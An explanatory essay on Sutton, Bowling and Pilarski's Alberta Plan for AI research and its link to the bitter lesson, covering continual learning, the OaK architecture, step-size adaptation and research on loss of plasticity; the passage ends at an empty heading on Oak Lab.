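# The Alberta Plan for AI research and Richard Sutton's bitter lesson

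## What is the Alberta Plan, and how does it follow from the bitter lesson?

The Alberta Plan is a programme of basic research in artificial intelligence (AI). Its goal is a computer agent that keeps learning from its own interaction with the world for as long as it runs, and that becomes more capable as computing power grows. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out the programme for the next five to ten years in a short draft, *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*. They want to understand how intelligence works as computation, and they leave aside the immediate uses of existing techniques. The draft contains a research vision, which they expect to stay fairly stable, and a list of twelve steps, which they expect to keep revising. The steps lead to complete agent designs such as the OaK architecture.

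Richard Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski are professors at the University of Alberta in Edmonton and fellows of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning and co-wrote a leading textbook on it with Andrew Barto. When the plan appeared, the three also led DeepMind Alberta, the first research office that the London company DeepMind opened outside the United Kingdom. Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton* (2017) reported the news that July, and DeepMind let all three keep their professorships. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* (2023) reported that DeepMind had decided to close the office amid cost cuts at its parent company, and it had shut by the middle of that year. According to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton*, Sutton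 then proposed a donor-funded non-profit, OpenMind Research, to carry out the plan and share its results openly. By 2026 he had also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed.

Sutton has high hopes for the work. In Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), he puts the chance that someone will create a roughly human-like AI by 2030 at about one in four. He also describes the plan as a retreat, because researchers go back to the simplest settings in which each problem arises and try to solve it there first.

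### Observation, action and reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives an observation many times a second, such as a bump on its left side or a low battery reading, and responds with an action, such as turning or driving on. It also receives a reward, which is a single number, perhaps +1 for each gram of dust and −50 if the battery dies far from the charger. The robot tries to maximise its total reward. Driving back to the charger earns nothing at the time, but it may be the best action because it avoids the later penalty.

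The designer's choice of reward therefore fixes the goal. *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), a thesis that Sutton supervised, gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives a reward of −1 on every time step. The agent loses the least by taking the shortest route out, so nobody has to describe that route to it.

In the Alberta Plan, the agent learns only from its experience, which is the three streams of observations, actions and rewards. It observes only part of its environment (the vacuum cleaner cannot see into the next room), so it has to keep its own summary of the past, which researchers call its state. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Its value function predicts how much reward will follow from a state, and its transition model predicts which state and reward an action will lead to. An agent with such a model can plan by trying out actions in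 the model before taking them in the world.

### The bitter lesson

The reasoning behind the plan appeared earlier in *The Bitter Lesson*, a blog post in which Sutton (2019) looked back over seventy years of AI research. He concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a wide margin. He explained that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades but seems nearly constant over the few years of a typical research project. During that time, the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what experts know. A little later, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one that relies on expert knowledge.

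Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding the special structure of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned a value function by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more computation beat systems with hand-built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges or cylinders, but deep neural networks replaced those methods and performed much better.

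Sutton sees the same pattern in every case. Researchers try to build their knowledge into the agent, which helps in the short term and is satisfying to them. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning, and the lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost.

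All of that is a claim about history that a reader can check case by case. Sutton also advises researchers to build in only the general methods, search and learning, and let those methods discover what they can about space, objects or symmetry. A person could accept the history but reject the advice, which assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper and doesn't suit a team that can't wait, such as one with a product due next year. Sutton also chose the four cases himself, and in all of them machines had easy access to practice games or recorded data.

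Sutton has a second argument for this advice, which doesn't depend on the falling cost of computation. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world outside them is, so no set of simple notions written down by a designer could ever be adequate. This argument matters more for the Alberta Plan than the victories in chess and Go.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. Sutton's advice goes beyond the soft reading, which is only a claim about history, but stops short of the hard one, since he thinks the field still lacks the right learning methods and he has spent his career looking for them.

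### Where the human ingenuity goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks posted a reply, *A Better Lesson*, within a week or so. He argued that the winning systems had always relied on human knowledge, which had only moved to different parts of the work. Convolutional neural networks, the great success in image labelling, work as well as they do because people designed their front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. Systems perform worse when designers leave such knowledge out. Brooks mentions a network for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would do so, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Training the network on more labelled pictures would shift the human work to labelling,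 and people would still have to choose the architecture and the training regime.

Brooks also objected to the amount of power and computation required. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for their computing, compared with 20 for a human brain, and some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip had grown from one year to twenty.

Brooks is right about convolution, and Sutton had already partly conceded the point, because his paragraph on vision lists convolution and certain invariances as the notions that modern networks retain. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said more explicitly that the bitter lesson allows, and even requires, "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale with computation. He sees no conflict in principle between prior knowledge and learning, but he complains that people who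 are fond of prior knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

This clarification resolves much of the dispute over architectures, since convolution is a human idea that keeps helping as networks grow. It also makes the lesson harder to apply, because a researcher with two ideas often cannot tell which will scale until someone has spent the money to test them.

The Alberta Plan ended up close to Brooks's position on labels. It classes human-labelled training sets with the methods that do not scale, whereas in 2019 Sutton had counted learning from "huge training sets" as part of the success of computation in speech recognition. Sutton and Brooks still disagree about the energy trend. Sutton's 2026 arithmetic assumes a doubling every eighteen months, or a hundredfold increase in ten years. Oak Lab aims to run a trillion-parameter model on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the brain, though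 Javed grants that this is impossible with current technology.

### The plan's four commitments

Sutton and colleagues name four features that distinguish their approach: ordinary experience, temporal uniformity, attention to computation, and an interest in other agents. Two of these follow fairly directly from the bitter lesson.

The Alberta Plan's commitment to ordinary experience rules out special training sets, human assistance and access to the inner workings of the environment. The plan accepts that human input can improve an AI system, but excludes it because the supply of human input does not grow with computing power, while a running agent produces new data on every time step.

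Simulators are a hard case for this argument. The Sequoia interviewers pointed out that several newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed answered that engineers have to build each simulator and repair it whenever it turns out to differ from real roads. He is happy for an agent to learn from a simulator it has made itself, since the agent can correct the errors without an engineer. His answer shows that the engineers' approach takes a lot of work to repeat for every new task, but not that it fails, and for a task as valuable as driving, the work may be worth it.

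The Alberta Plan cites the bitter lesson by name in its commitment to computational limits. It adds that computing power is never infinite, and that using it efficiently matters more as it grows, because it then accounts for more of the agent's performance. An agent that must react quickly needs time steps too short to work out the best action in each one. The plan therefore has a fast policy that always supplies some action, while slower planning improves that policy in the background. For example, a vacuum cleaner near a staircase can brake first and work out a route afterwards.

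Temporal uniformity is the rule that the agent's algorithms treat every time step alike. There is no training period with extra information, and no period when rewards count for more. If the agent learns, plans or constructs new concepts at all, it does so on every step. The Alberta Plan describes the rule as partly a self-imposed discipline, adopted because it reduces the number of possible designs, and allows that some situations may justify an exception.

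The rule that learning should never stop does not follow from the bitter lesson, so it needs some other premise. By Sutton's account, learning played no big role in the 1997 chess program. A Go program can learn from self-play for weeks, stop learning before it competes, and still exploit a great deal of computation.

The interest in other agents is more a choice of subject than a deduction from the bitter lesson. An environment may contain other intelligent agents that respond to what the first agent does, so the first agent may have to learn to communicate, cooperate and compete. The Alberta Plan includes machines that amplify a person's own abilities, as an intelligent prosthesis might. The bitter lesson only restricts how an agent comes to know about others. Sutton listed "multiple agents" among the things that designers should not try to capture in simple built-in notions, so the agent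 has to learn about them as it learns about everything else.

### Why learning should never stop

The missing premise is the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton wrote up in a 2024 paper of that name. It holds that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents. Cheaper computing seems unlikely to close the gap, since it makes the other agents more complex too. Javed's earlier formulation, in a talk summarised by Amii (2023), was more cautious. It says that in "many problems", rather than all of them, the agent lacks the capacity to represent the best policy or value function, even with infinite data.

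A changing world is enough reason for an agent to keep learning, but the big world hypothesis gives a reason that applies even if nothing changes. An agent with limited capacity is like a walker who can carry only one page of an atlas. The walker does better to swap pages along the way than to carry a single page that averages the whole country.

Koop's thesis contains a worked example, which she had published the year before with Sutton and Silver in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*. Her Half-Moon World has twenty positions, ten black and ten white, with each colour in one unbroken stretch. An agent wanders at random from one position to the next. Now and then it looks at the colour beneath it, and its task is to predict the probability that it will see black. It has room for a single adjustable number, the weight w, from which it computes its prediction y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).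 After each look it applies the rule

w ← w + α(s − y)

where s is 1 for black and 0 for white. The step size α sets how far one error moves the weight.

The world's rules never change, and half of it is black, so the best fixed prediction is 0.5. Koop scores predictions by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. An agent that keeps learning with a large step size does much better, because its prediction climbs towards 1 while it wanders in the black region and falls towards 0 after it crosses into the white. When the agent looked on 80% of time steps, its loss was 0.10. The loss rose to 0.24 at 50% and 0.45 at 20%, as the agent went longer between looks, but it was still below 0.69. With an extremely large step size, the agent became overconfident and did worse than the fixed prediction.

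The same effect appeared in Go on a five-by-five board. One program learned a single way of evaluating positions and kept it. Its opponent started every game with nothing learned and learned during play by simulating games from the current position. The second program won most of the games and spent less time learning overall.

These results show that a small agent can gain by continuing to adapt in an unchanging world, but not quite that its weights have to change. In the Half-Moon World the weight serves as a memory of recent colours, and a frozen program that stored the last colour it saw and predicted it with a suitable fixed confidence would do about as well. Javed accepts in the 2026 interview that an agent's state can handle some of the adaptation, but he insists that the weights must be able to change too. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and learn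 to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. That is a good argument from change, but the argument from size also requires that no fixed rule for updating a limited memory would serve an agent well in every part of a big world.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) have tried to formalise the hypothesis. They model the agent as a small program running inside its environment, much as a pattern of cells can carry out computations inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that follow simple local rules. The world is therefore always larger than the agent, however large the agent grows. They show that any agent that stops learning in this setting is suboptimal, but the result depends on the goal they give it, which they call interactivity. An agent with this goal seeks behaviour that becomes ever more complex while remaining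 predictable from its past. In the experiments, they measure interactivity by how much lower an agent's prediction error is than that of a counterpart that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops can hardly score well. The Alberta Plan's agent pursues reward instead, and for that goal the case for never ceasing to learn still rests on examples like Koop's and on how far the world exceeds the agent's capacity in the task at hand.

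## How are the twelve steps meant to produce an intelligent agent?

### The base agent

An agent that never stops learning has no separate time for retraining, so each of its parts must learn while the agent acts. Sutton and colleagues begin with a simple design, the base agent, which has four parts: perception, reactive policies, value functions and a transition model. Perception combines the previous state with the latest observation and action to produce the current state, which the other three parts use.

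Perception, the policies and the value functions run in the foreground, on every time step. A household robot, for example, has to take in a camera image, choose a movement and evaluate its situation before the next image arrives. Planning runs in the background and may need many time steps to reach a useful answer. Learning happens in the foreground for all four parts, so even the transition model changes a little with each new event.

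The base agent can have several policies, each with its own value function. One policy is trained to maximize reward, while another might only steer a robot to its charger. The later steps of the plan depend on these extra policies.

Researchers need good algorithms for an agent's parts before they can build a complete agent, but they can't be sure which parts it needs until they build one. Sutton and colleagues accept that working on the parts and the whole agent at once will waste some effort. They number the steps in a natural order but expect researchers to depart from it.

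| Stage | Step | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, prediction and control | 1 | Learn continually from given features |
| | 2 | Find new features |
| | 3 | Predict signals in a stream of experience |
| | 4 | Learn to choose actions |
| | 5 | Predict with average reward |
| | 6 | Control the agent in problems that never end |
| Planning and first prototypes | 7 | Plan with average reward |
| | 8 | Prototype-AI I: join learning to a one-step model |
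| | 9 | Decide what to plan about, and explore |
| Abstraction and complete agents | 10 | Prototype-AI II: the STOMP progression |
| | 11 | Prototype-AI III: the OaK architecture |
| | 12 | Prototype-IA: amplify another agent's intelligence |

### Step 1: a step size for every weight

Step 1 is about the simplest learner that still faces a changing world. It receives a list of inputs xᵢ, multiplies each by a weight wᵢ, and adds up the results to get a prediction y. Then it sees the correct answer y* and adjusts every weight:

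wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

The Alberta Plan's version also learns a constant offset and rescales each input using running estimates of its mean and spread. The step size αᵢ has a subscript because each weight has its own step size. Usually, an expert picks one step size for all the weights.

Suppose a learner has two inputs and only the first matters. The weights are (2, 0), the inputs are (1, 1) and the target is 3. The prediction is 2, so the error is 1. A shared step size of 0.1 moves both weights by 0.1, to (2.1, 0.1). Separate step sizes of 0.5 and 0.01 move them to (2.5, 0.01), so the relevant weight changes faster and the irrelevant one barely changes. Raising the shared step size to 0.5 would move the weights to (2.5, 0.5). The prediction for these inputs would then be exactly 3, but half of the correction would come from the irrelevant weight. The next time the second input appeared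 alone, the learner would predict 0.5 instead of 0.

The learner doesn't know in advance which input matters. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm called IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta) that works it out from the history of each weight. IDBD stores two more numbers per weight. One is βᵢ, the logarithm of the step size. The other is hᵢ, a fading record of the weight's recent changes. Before each weight update, IDBD adjusts the step size:

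βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ(y* − y)xᵢhᵢ, and αᵢ = exp(βᵢ)

The number θ sets how fast the step sizes change. If the new correction points the same way as the recent ones, the product is positive and the step size grows, because the weight has been moving too slowly towards its best value. If the corrections keep cancelling, the weight is overshooting or responding to noise, and its step size shrinks. With θ = 0.1, an error of 1, an input of 1 and hᵢ = 0.5, βᵢ rises by 0.05 and the step size grows by about 5%. Errors push the weight on an irrelevant input up about as often as down, so its step size drifts towards zero.

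*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compared IDBD with Adam and RMSProp, two widely used methods for training neural networks. In one test the learner had twenty inputs. Fifteen had a true weight of zero. The other five had weights of +1 or −1, and one of these five weights flipped its sign every twenty examples. IDBD did as well as a learner that knew which fifteen inputs to ignore and used the best fixed step size for the rest. Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than the plain rule with one shared step size. They scale each step by the typical size of recent corrections, and since all twenty inputs varied by the same amount, they ended up with nearly the same step size for every weight.

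A second test had a single target that drifted at a changing speed. Faster drift requires a larger step size, but it also produces larger errors, and RMSProp responds to larger errors by taking smaller steps. RMSProp therefore changed the step size in the wrong direction each time, while IDBD tracked the best step size closely.

These are small linear problems chosen to expose the difference, and Degris and colleagues acknowledge that IDBD is itself sensitive to the setting of θ. When they varied the size of the true weights from 0.1 to 10, the best θ shifted by five orders of magnitude. An expert who no longer has to choose α may therefore have to choose θ with great care, although a later variant called Autostep is meant to remove that need. Using such methods in deep networks was still an open question when they wrote.

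Sutton is counting on separate step sizes to prevent catastrophic forgetting. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he explained that most weights in a large network would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them. But in the algorithm, the record hᵢ consists of past changes to the weight, so it is also tiny when the step size is tiny. A weight that has nearly stopped moving will therefore be slow to start again after the world changes.

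### From features to actions

The learner in Step 1 can learn which features are useful, but it cannot make new ones. Suppose a robot gets stuck only where it is dark and the clearance is low, such as under a sofa. No weighted sum of "dark" and "low clearance" can predict this exactly. The robot needs a third feature that is on only when both the others are.

Step 2 is about finding such features. The agent has room for only a limited number of the endless possible combinations, so it has to generate promising candidates, test them and discard the worst. A new feature has no track record, and testing it takes time and space that another feature could have used. An old feature that looks useless now may matter again later. It may also contribute to several predictions or be part of other features, which makes its overall usefulness hard to measure. Sutton and colleagues raise these problems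 without settling on an algorithm. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called this step almost the most important, because it would unlock everything else. He thinks that gradient descent, the usual way of training a network by many small corrections, is too slow at finding features unless something else keeps proposing new units, as his group's continual backpropagation does.

Step 3 moves from separate examples to a stream of experience, in which each moment depends on the one before. The agent learns general value functions, which predict the total of any signal, not only reward. The robot might predict how much charge it will use before it next docks. The agent's features can include traces of older signals, so this is the first step that involves perception.

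Step 4 adds action. In an actor-critic method, the critic learns a value function and the actor shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than the critic predicted. Sutton and colleagues want to start with a repeated choice among a few actions, like choosing which slot machine to play, and combine control with feature finding later.

### Why average reward?

Total reward works well as a goal in a game that ends. But a robot that runs forever could accumulate unlimited reward under many policies, both good and mediocre, so their totals can't be used to rank them. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, however, a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its weight, and a robot that acts ten times a second takes 500 steps in 50 seconds.

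Discounting also doesn't change how policies rank over a whole lifetime. Each reward counts fully in the value of the state just before it, γ times as much in the state before that, γ² in the one before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the discounted value, averaged over all the states the agent passes through, is the average reward per step multiplied by that constant. Steps 5 to 7 aim at average reward directly. This also suits temporal uniformity, because a reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

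The agent keeps a running estimate r̄ of its average reward per step, and learns from the error

δ = R − r̄ + v(S′) − v(S)

where R is the reward just received, S the old state and S′ the new one. The value v now measures how much better or worse than average the future looks from a state. Suppose the robot averages 0.5 per step and its battery is low. It drives towards the charger, collects nothing, and reaches a state worth 4 from one worth 3. The error is 0 − 0.5 + 4 − 3 = +0.5, so the step was better than expected. If it had stayed to pick up a gram of dust for a reward of 1 and let the value fall from 3 to 1, the error would have been −1.5.

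For a course of action that ends, Sutton and colleagues suggest learning the ordinary total reward and the expected duration separately. The agent can then multiply the duration by the average reward rate, r̄, and subtract the result from the total reward. If r̄ is 0.5, a ten-step trip that earns 1 scores 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4, before adding the value of the state where it ends.

Step 6 supplies test problems that never end, because most existing ones consisted of episodes that each started afresh. Step 7 extends average reward to planning, and Step 8 combines the earlier steps into a first complete prototype, whose model predicts only one time step ahead. Sutton and colleagues expect this agent to be weak and "perhaps not all that impressive". Step 9 concerns the order in which the agent considers states, which greatly affects how fast it plans. For example, if a robot discovers that a door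 is shut, it should first reconsider the rooms that lead to the door.

### One feature's route through the STOMP progression

A model that predicts only one time step ahead is of little use to a robot crossing a house, which takes hundreds of time steps. Step 10 gives the agent options, which are ways of behaving that can last many time steps. There are countless possible options, so the agent needs a way to choose which to learn. In the STOMP progression, it does this by turning each of its highest-ranked features into a subtask. One such feature might be "at the charger", which is 1 when the robot has docked and 0 otherwise.

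**Subtask.** The obvious subtask would be to reach the charger as quickly as possible. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the agent should keep counting its ordinary reward along the way. When it stops in state s, it receives a stopping value:

z(s) = v(s) + (w̄ − w)x(s)

Here v(s) is the ordinary value of the state, x(s) is the feature, w is the feature's current weight in the value function, and w̄ is one of the highest values this weight has had. The second term is a bonus for stopping where the feature is high. If docking currently adds 2 to the value of a state but has at times added 10, the bonus is 8. The bonus lets the robot learn a good way to the charger before it badly needs to recharge. Without it, the subtask would nearly repeat the main task, and solving it would add little. A feature whose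 weight never changes makes a poor subtask, because the agent can learn its worth once and doesn't need to plan about it again.

The robot learns an **option**, which is a policy for the subtask and a rule for when to stop. Suppose it can take a six-step route across a fringed rug, with a penalty of 4 for tangled brushes, or a ten-step route along a wall, with a reward of 1 for picking up a gram of dust. After a time penalty of 0.5 per step, the rug scores −7 and the wall −4. Both routes end with the same bonus, so the robot learns to follow the wall. It stops when the stopping value is at least as high as the value of carrying on. It can also learn the option while doing something else, by giving more weight to experience that resembles what the option would have done.

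**Model.** Next the agent learns what the option does from each starting state. From the living room, it might predict that the robot will reach the charger in ten steps and receive a reward of 1, without having to predict each turn of the wheels.

**Planning.** The planner compares options and single actions on the same scale. If the end state is worth 12, the ten-step trip to the charger scores −4 + 12 = 8 in a single look ahead. Cleaning for one more step might earn 1, lose 0.5 for time and lead to a state worth 6, for a total of 6.5. The planner therefore raises its estimate of the current state's value towards 8 and shifts the reactive policy towards leaving for the charger.

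Sutton, Machado and colleagues used a small grid of two rooms joined by a doorway to test whether options should take ordinary reward into account. The direct route to the doorway crossed a field with a penalty of 1 per step, and a roundabout route avoided it. One planner had an option that took reward into account, and another had an option that followed the shortest path to the doorway. Compared with a planner that had only single actions, the first found a good policy far faster and the second was slower, perhaps because it spent time on a route that rarely belonged to a good plan.

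The bonus needs to be a sensible size, because a very large one made the agent go straight through the penalty field, as it would if it ignored reward. Planning was still fast with a bonus ten times the original. The experiment supports this kind of subtask more than it supports the whole progression, because the researchers chose the doorway feature themselves, used discounted tasks with a definite end, and ran the four stages one after another. Step 10 calls for average reward without episodes, and the stages should eventually run simultaneously.

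### OaK: keeping what helps

An agent that only adds options will accumulate bad ones, so Step 11, the OaK architecture, adds feedback that removes them. Sutton, Machado and colleagues call an option useful if the planner chooses its model over the others in at least one state, since otherwise the option doesn't affect any plan. If the charger option never proved useful, the agent would delete it along with its model and subtask and use the space for a feature it had not yet tried. The agent also keeps ranking its features by how much they help learning and planning. When the ranking changes, the subtasks change, and then the options and models that depend on them change too.

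Abstractions can build on one another, because an option gives the agent new experience, from which it constructs new features, which it uses to form new subtasks. Judging whether an option is useful is harder than the outline suggests, because an option for escaping a burning house would look useless on almost every day of the agent's life. A rule that deletes anything that hasn't helped recently would delete that option, and the 2022 plan doesn't specify how long the agent should wait before deleting one.

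Step 11 also includes an option keyboard, on which each key stands for one feature's option and the agent can play several keys as a chord. A robot might play "at the charger" and "dustbin empty" together. In one design, the agent blends the two policies it already has. In the other, it treats the chord as a new subtask that rewards both features when the subtask ends, which takes more learning but can produce behaviour that neither policy contains.

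Sutton has since made feature construction an explicit part of the progression. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of one of his talks, describes a progression that now has five stages, called FC-STOMP, and a learned step size for every weight. The blogger galtay's notes on a 2025 talk list eight processes that run in parallel. The last records how useful everything has been and determines what is kept.

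In 2026 Sutton described the same design in terms of play. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he showed an MIT audience a baby moving from toy to toy and argued that the baby was setting itself problems, such as getting a toy to make its sound again. In Shanghai that July, he criticised researchers who treat a world model as a low-level physics simulator. He said a proper model should answer questions like whether taking a certain job would make one happy, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. Such questions are much more abstract than a doorway between two rooms, and the layers of abstraction that would connect the two are still a proposal.

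### Intelligence amplification and the open problems

In Step 12, the agent helps a second agent, which may be a person, to decide faster and better. Sutton and colleagues imagine two versions. The first, an "exo-cerebellum", supplies predictions and features, and might warn the wearer of an artificial hand that a cup is about to slip. The second, an "exo-cortex", also forms policies and plans on its partner's behalf. They expect work on this step and on robotics to run alongside the other steps.

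The last steps are the least concrete. Sutton and colleagues consider value functions and reactive policies the best understood parts of the agent, though even these need work on average reward and continual learning in nonlinear networks. How to plan well with approximate models, options and chance events is less clear. In the Sequoia interview, Javed said current systems cannot plan at all with abstractions they have discovered themselves.

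The Tech reported that Sutton told his MIT audience he had no large-scale example of OaK to show, mainly because reliable continual learning was still missing. Even with reliable continual learning, researchers would still have to make the parts work together. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that a long-lived agent should have, including stable memory, bounded use of resources and hierarchical planning. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent shows all ten.

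The Alberta Plan describes perception as perhaps the least understood part. The robot cannot see its charger from the kitchen, so its state has to preserve whatever it will need to find the way back. It cannot store everything, and what is worth keeping depends on the values, options and models that it will learn later. Those parts learn only from the state that perception gives them. Engineers have often avoided this problem by designing perception by hand, for example by having an agent that plays Atari video games remember the last four frames of the screen. Four frames are enough to show which way a ball is moving, but a robot that left its charger an hour ago needs a longer memory and has to learn what to store in it.

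## How does the evidence since 2022 bear on the plan?

Most of the evidence concerns the plan's early steps. The best-known result bears on Step 2, in which the agent has to keep finding new features. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) showed that ordinary deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn if training goes on long enough. Sutton is one of the paper's six authors.

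### How networks stop learning

The researchers built a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then labelled 200 new images. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so falling accuracy would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

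On the early tasks, the network reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th, it did at best slightly better than a linear network, which only adds up weighted inputs and has no features of its own, and at some step sizes it did worse. Accuracy fell even though the researchers reset the output weights at every change of task, which gave the network a clue it would not get in the real world.

In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints earned reward mainly for moving forwards. It learned by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm also used to train LLMs on human feedback. The ant's walking improved for about 3 million time steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every episode, although its environment had not changed. Such experiments typically stop at 3 million steps, so researchers would rarely have seen the collapse.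 Dohare and colleagues attribute it to forgetting as well as loss of plasticity, since the ant first lost a good way of walking and then could not learn one again.

Part of the cause is that some units die, meaning they stop changing. A typical unit outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive, and if the input is never positive, no error signal reaches the unit's weights. In a test with scrambled pictures of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks. The weights also kept growing, and many of the units became nearly redundant. With Adam, the default optimizer in deep reinforcement learning, about 60% of the units died.

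### Replacing little-used units

A network starts out with small random weights. This variety gives backpropagation, the standard method for tracing an error back to the weights behind it, something to work with. Long training uses the variety up. Continual backpropagation keeps adding more by restarting a few of the least useful units:

1. After each update, the algorithm scores every hidden unit by u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h|Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the w are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the running average.
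2. It considers only units older than a set age, for example 1,000 updates.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of these units to a running count. With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the count grows by about 0.005 per update, so a replacement falls due roughly every 200 updates.
4. It then takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

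The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it does not change what the network already does. Its score also starts at zero, so it needs the protected period. Ordinary backpropagation then increases its outgoing weights if the unit is useful.

On the ImageNet series, continual backpropagation stayed accurate for 5,000 tasks and beat every other method. A network restarted from scratch for each task would have been almost as accurate, but on the 5,000th task it needed about 125 passes through the images, while continual backpropagation needed ten. With continual backpropagation and mild L2 regularization, which pulls every weight towards zero, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

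Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained deep learning requires a random component that does not follow the gradient. But in their own experiments, L2 regularization, which involves no randomness, also preserved plasticity on its own for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It did less well on the scrambled digits and on another walking robot, so the random restarts do seem to help, but keeping the weights small apparently accounts for much of the benefit.

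The algorithm also needs tuning. The researchers tried many combinations of step size and replacement rate on the ImageNet series and kept the one with the best average over all 5,000 tasks. An agent with only one lifetime can't repeat it to compare settings. *Position* (2026), which argues that reinforcement learning systems should keep learning after deployment, recommends that researchers treat tuning as part of deployment and stop hiding it in an earlier phase.

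Continual backpropagation does not address catastrophic forgetting. A unit's score reflects only recent data, so the algorithm may restart a unit that an old task depends on. The ImageNet series rarely repeats a task, so it would not reveal the damage. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" if researchers combine this algorithm with a separate step size for every weight. He described combining them well as work for the next couple of years.

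The paper doesn't test LLMs either, because a systematic study takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network, and a single LLM training run costs millions of dollars. Dohare and colleagues don't expect large gains for a model that learns from a huge dataset and is then fine-tuned on a few tasks, because loss of plasticity builds up over many tasks. In one of their tests, which added image classes five at a time, the ordinary network did better than one trained from scratch until it had about 40 classes.

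### Learning one moment at a time

Steps 3 and 4 require an agent to predict and act while learning from each moment as it arrives. Most deep reinforcement learning systems instead store past experience in a replay buffer and train on batches of it, which averages out noise. Without the buffer, deep networks have often failed to learn at all. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues, again including Sutton, trace much of this problem to the step size, which controls how much the weights change but not how much the prediction changes.

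Suppose a prediction is off by 2 and the step size is 0.1. The update will change the prediction by about 0.1 × 2 × g, where g is the squared length of the gradient and measures how sensitive the prediction is to the weights. If g is 4, the prediction moves by 0.8. If g is 100, it moves by 20, ten times the size of the error. Sharifnassab and colleagues instead choose what fraction η of the error to remove, then compute the step size as α = η/g. With η = 0.1, the prediction moves by 0.2 in both cases. They limit changes to the policy in a similar way.

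They tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games, with no stored data and at most one update per time step. On a simulated humanoid it scored 6,227, against 4,920 for StreamAC, an earlier method of the same kind. It was also much less fragile when the researchers stopped rescaling the rewards. StreamAC's score on the simulated ant fell from 4,898 to 558, while the new method's fell only from 5,513 to 5,423. In several environments the new method closed most of the gap to methods with a replay buffer. One of those, SAC, needs more than 100 times as much computation per update, so the new method offers the kind of efficiency the plan requires.

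However, the experiments used discounted rewards, whereas the plan uses average reward from Step 5 on. Sharifnassab and colleagues also warn that a large weight update made where the network's output is insensitive to its weights can disrupt its predictions elsewhere. They checked for 5 million time steps that updates had the intended size, a tenth as long as Dohare and colleagues trained their ant.

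Learning from a stream is harder still for robots. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), researchers have trained robots this way to reach with an arm or steer a Roomba, but walking on four legs and handling objects are difficult to learn from scratch with this method.

### Oak Lab and the distance left

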